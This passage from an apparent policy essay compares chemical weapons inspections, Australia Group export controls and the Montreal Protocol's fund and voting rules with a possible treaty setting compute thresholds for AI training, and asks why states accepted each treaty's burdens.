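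The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires governments to declare any site that made more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals in the previous year. For a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons, the threshold is 30 tonnes per plant, but inspections begin only above 200 tonnes. A compute treaty could likewise set a low threshold for declaring a cluster and a higher one for inspecting it.

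These thresholds spread the burden much more widely than the duty to destroy weapons did. At the end of 2024, 5,072 sites in 80 of the 193 member states were subject to inspection (OPCW 2025). The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections that year and inspected more often where the danger was greater. Inspectors visited 39 per cent of Schedule 1 sites, 18 per cent of Schedule 2 sites and about 3 per cent of the rest.

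For third-schedule sites and other large factories, the treaty also limits how many inspections a state can receive in a year. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower:

| Declared sites | Most inspections in a year | As a share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The OPCW chooses the other large factories to inspect at random, but gives weight to an "equitable geographical distribution". As a result, a factory in a country with a small industry can face a higher chance of inspection than an identical one in a country with a huge industry. If a compute treaty used the same formula for clusters, inspectors would visit a smaller share of American clusters than of Malaysian ones. Allocating inspections by computing capacity would be fairer, and most of them would then take place in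 the United States.

Tracking trade involves still more countries. Only 31 states had Schedule 3 sites large enough for inspection, but 124 traded those chemicals in 2023. This is good evidence that a production threshold can bind a few states while enforcing it requires records from many. The same would probably be true of chips.

The records are also poor. The exporting and importing states' declarations did not match for 567 of the 807 larger transfers of second- and third-schedule chemicals declared for 2023, or 70 per cent. Most of these discrepancies may be clerical errors, but an inspector can't immediately tell which ones are. A chip registry could be more accurate because chips, unlike bulk chemicals, can be numbered individually.

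The OPCW made 241 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomes an agreement to return to that number in 2027. Even at that rate, inspectors would need about 21 years to visit every site once. That may be enough to deter a chemical company from making weapons on the side, but it would not be enough to enforce a cap on AI training, because a forbidden run could begin and end between two visits.

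### The Australia Group

The chemical treaty's equal rules did not end separate export controls. In the 1980s Iraq bought ingredients for chemical weapons from Western companies and used the weapons against Iran. Australia brought exporting countries together in 1985 to prevent such sales. The resulting Australia Group now includes 42 countries and the European Union, and its members harmonise their controls on chemicals, biological agents and related equipment (Australia Group, 2026). Each government still decides which exports to allow.

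About 150 members of the Convention are outside the group. Many developing states, with Iran among the most persistent, have called the controls discriminatory. They rely on Article XI, which bars members from keeping restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the Convention and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. They argue that a state that has renounced chemical weapons and accepts inspections has already given the assurance exporters are entitled to. In their view, when some exporters demand more, they treat that state as a suspect under rules it had no part in writing.

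The group's members answer that the Convention also forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, so they need to know who is buying. Gregory French, speaking for Australia, told the other members in *Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French* that such controls support global security and allow legitimate trade to continue. The members' argument has some force because joining a treaty doesn't prove that a government is honest. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW spent the following decade trying to establish whether it had declared everything.

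But suspicion of Syria doesn't explain why every other outsider should meet conditions set by the group. In 1992, while governments were finishing the Convention, the group's members promised to review their controls with the aim of removing them for states that complied fully, but the controls remain more than 30 years later. IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* reports that in 2025 members even called for strict controls on exports of chloropicrin, a chemical with civilian uses that Russian forces had allegedly used as a weapon in Ukraine.

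The dispute has become a routine part of the OPCW's work. In 2011 the member states adopted a framework for the "full implementation" of Article XI, and the OPCW still reports on it every year (OPCW 2025). A Pakistani delegate was leading consultations on the subject in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). At the members' conference in November 2025, Uganda gave a joint statement for China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states (Non-Aligned Movement 2025). China would probably seek the same allies in talks about chips.

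These controls predate the Convention by 12 years. American chip controls, which began in 2022, would likewise predate any compute treaty. The Australia Group experience suggests that signing such a treaty would not remove them, and that a promise to review them would be worth little. Follower states would do better to insist on a date by which controls on compliant members must end.

Despite this resentment, developing states stayed in the Convention, and India, once a critic of the Australia Group, joined the group in 2018. But a Malaysian company might lose more from restrictions on advanced chips than most chemical importers lose by waiting for a licence.

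### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 aimed to end the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found mainly in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Rich countries had to act first because they had emitted most of the CFCs. They stopped nearly all production and use by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. All countries had the same final duty but different deadlines, in keeping with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

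A developing country qualified for the delay if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Because this threshold was per person, populous countries such as China and India could use a great deal in total and still qualify. A compute threshold per person would be much easier for China to stay under than for the United Arab Emirates. It would make little sense as a measure of danger, since the population of a developer's country doesn't affect how safe a model is.

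The delay alone did not persuade China and India, which stayed out at first because they expected to need cheap refrigeration and did not want to pay foreign companies for substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The fund received more than $4 billion from 1991 to 2023, and donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

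The treaty has worked unusually well. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Most of the early reductions were in rich countries, so the fund explains only part of this success, but it made phasing out the chemicals much easier for developing countries.

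Developing countries also have power under the protocol. They hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a contested decision needs a majority of each half. The protocol's members can tighten the limits on a chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The change then binds every member. Negotiators could use the same rule to lower a compute threshold when algorithms improved. The United States and China would still have to either accept that other states could outvote them or keep a veto.

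The protocol also bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, which gave importers a strong reason to join. Few governments now call this trade ban discriminatory, probably because any state could escape it by joining, and poor states would receive money if they did. Every UN member state has ratified the protocol.

Doing something similar for AI would cost more. Guaranteeing 100 countries some computing power would take $2.6 billion a year, around eight times the fund's present yearly budget, though leading AI companies could still afford it. Deciding how much a follower state has lost is a harder problem, because nobody can calculate what Brazil, for example, would have earned from a model it never trained. The fund's task is easier because a factory can bill it for new equipment.

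### Where the comparisons with AI fail

The nuclear analogy has attracted the most criticism. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) gives three reasons for rejecting it. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no ingredient that governments can control as they control enriched uranium and plutonium. And the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

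Access controls burden other states more for AI than for nuclear technology because AI is so widely used. A country that can't buy reactors can burn gas or build wind farms, but it has no comparable substitute for advanced chips. This strengthens the follower states' complaint about access controls, but not about a high threshold that applies only to training runs. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can regulate a general-purpose industry if they focus on a small part of it.

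Horowitz and Kahn question whether anyone can control the ingredients. They point to chip smuggling into China and expect Chinese companies to reproduce the technology eventually. They call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel works only if buyers have no other supplier. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the nuclear-related goods on the suppliers' lists has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield is more convincing about new chips over the next few years, while Horowitz and Kahn are more convincing about the longer term and about chips that have already gone missing.

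A finished model is software, so unlike chips or uranium, it can be copied. Once the OPCW has watched a tonne of sarin burn, that sarin is gone, but a company could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a portable drive. This is a serious problem for a treaty that tries to take existing models away. It is a much smaller problem for a rule about new training runs, because keeping a copy of an old model doesn't produce a larger one.

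AI's value increases gradually with capability, which makes the bargain easier in one way and harder in another. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without a bomb gets none of the deterrence that a bomb provides. A developer that stays just below a compute threshold still has a useful model, so a follower state gives up less than a state that forgoes the bomb. But a slightly better model is always worth something, so a leading state has no obvious place to stop and will worry about even small violations by a rival.

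Ownership of the technology also matters. Governments owned the chemical and nuclear weapons and could give them up without persuading shareholders, whereas the largest AI models belong mostly to companies. Private ownership did not stop the Montreal Protocol, but DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, supported limits once it expected to sell substitutes. The AI industry has no substitute to sell in place of a more capable model. Companies may also resist inspections. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s American drug companies, worried about trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons, and the treaty still has no inspections. An AI developer's methods are at least as valuable as a drug company's secrets and much easier to carry away.

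Scientists can also detect cheating on the Montreal Protocol from far away. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced at least about half of the increase to eastern China. These findings relied on air measurements from a few distant stations. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, so a compute treaty would have to rely more on inspectors and chip records, which burden other states.

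Horowitz and Kahn would take as a model bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common safety standards for a widely used technology. A compute threshold that triggered mandatory testing would fit this approach fairly well, but a cap on compute would not, because aviation standards make aircraft safer without limiting their size.

### Why states accepted the burdens

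Under each treaty, most of the states that bore a burden gave up something they could do without. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no plans for a bomb, the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, and producers of CFCs were close to having substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times its costs, mainly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if few other countries had done so.

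The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified, supports this explanation. Like the Montreal Protocol, it bound rich countries first, this time to limits on greenhouse gases. That July, before the negotiations had ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Cutting fossil fuel use looked far more expensive than replacing CFCs, and many senators feared that American jobs would move to China. A compute cap would meet the same objection in Washington if it bound American companies but not a competitor.

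Payment and influence seem to have mattered most to states that could weaken a treaty by staying out. China and India got a fund under the Montreal Protocol because other members' cuts would have achieved much less if the two had kept making CFCs. Smaller developing countries benefited from the same terms, though they could hardly have won them alone. In negotiations over AI, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have similar leverage through the chip supply chain. If they asked only for terms that suited themselves, countries such as Kenya and Bolivia would gain nothing from that leverage.

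Three treaties are too few to separate these causes, because wording, cost, money and military alliances all varied at once. Most states accepted all three, so the treaties reveal little about bargains that states rejected before there was a text to sign. They also come from a period when the United States was usually willing to pay for international agreements. The evidence is therefore a better guide to which terms have been possible than to what Washington or Beijing would sign.

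The earlier treaties offer more support for a compute threshold that triggers reporting and testing than for one that caps compute. Chemical companies in 80 countries file declarations and accept occasional inspections because they can go on making their products, and an AI developer that has to report and test a large model can usually go on selling it. None of the three treaties required a leading state to stop improving a technology it considered decisive for its wealth and military power.
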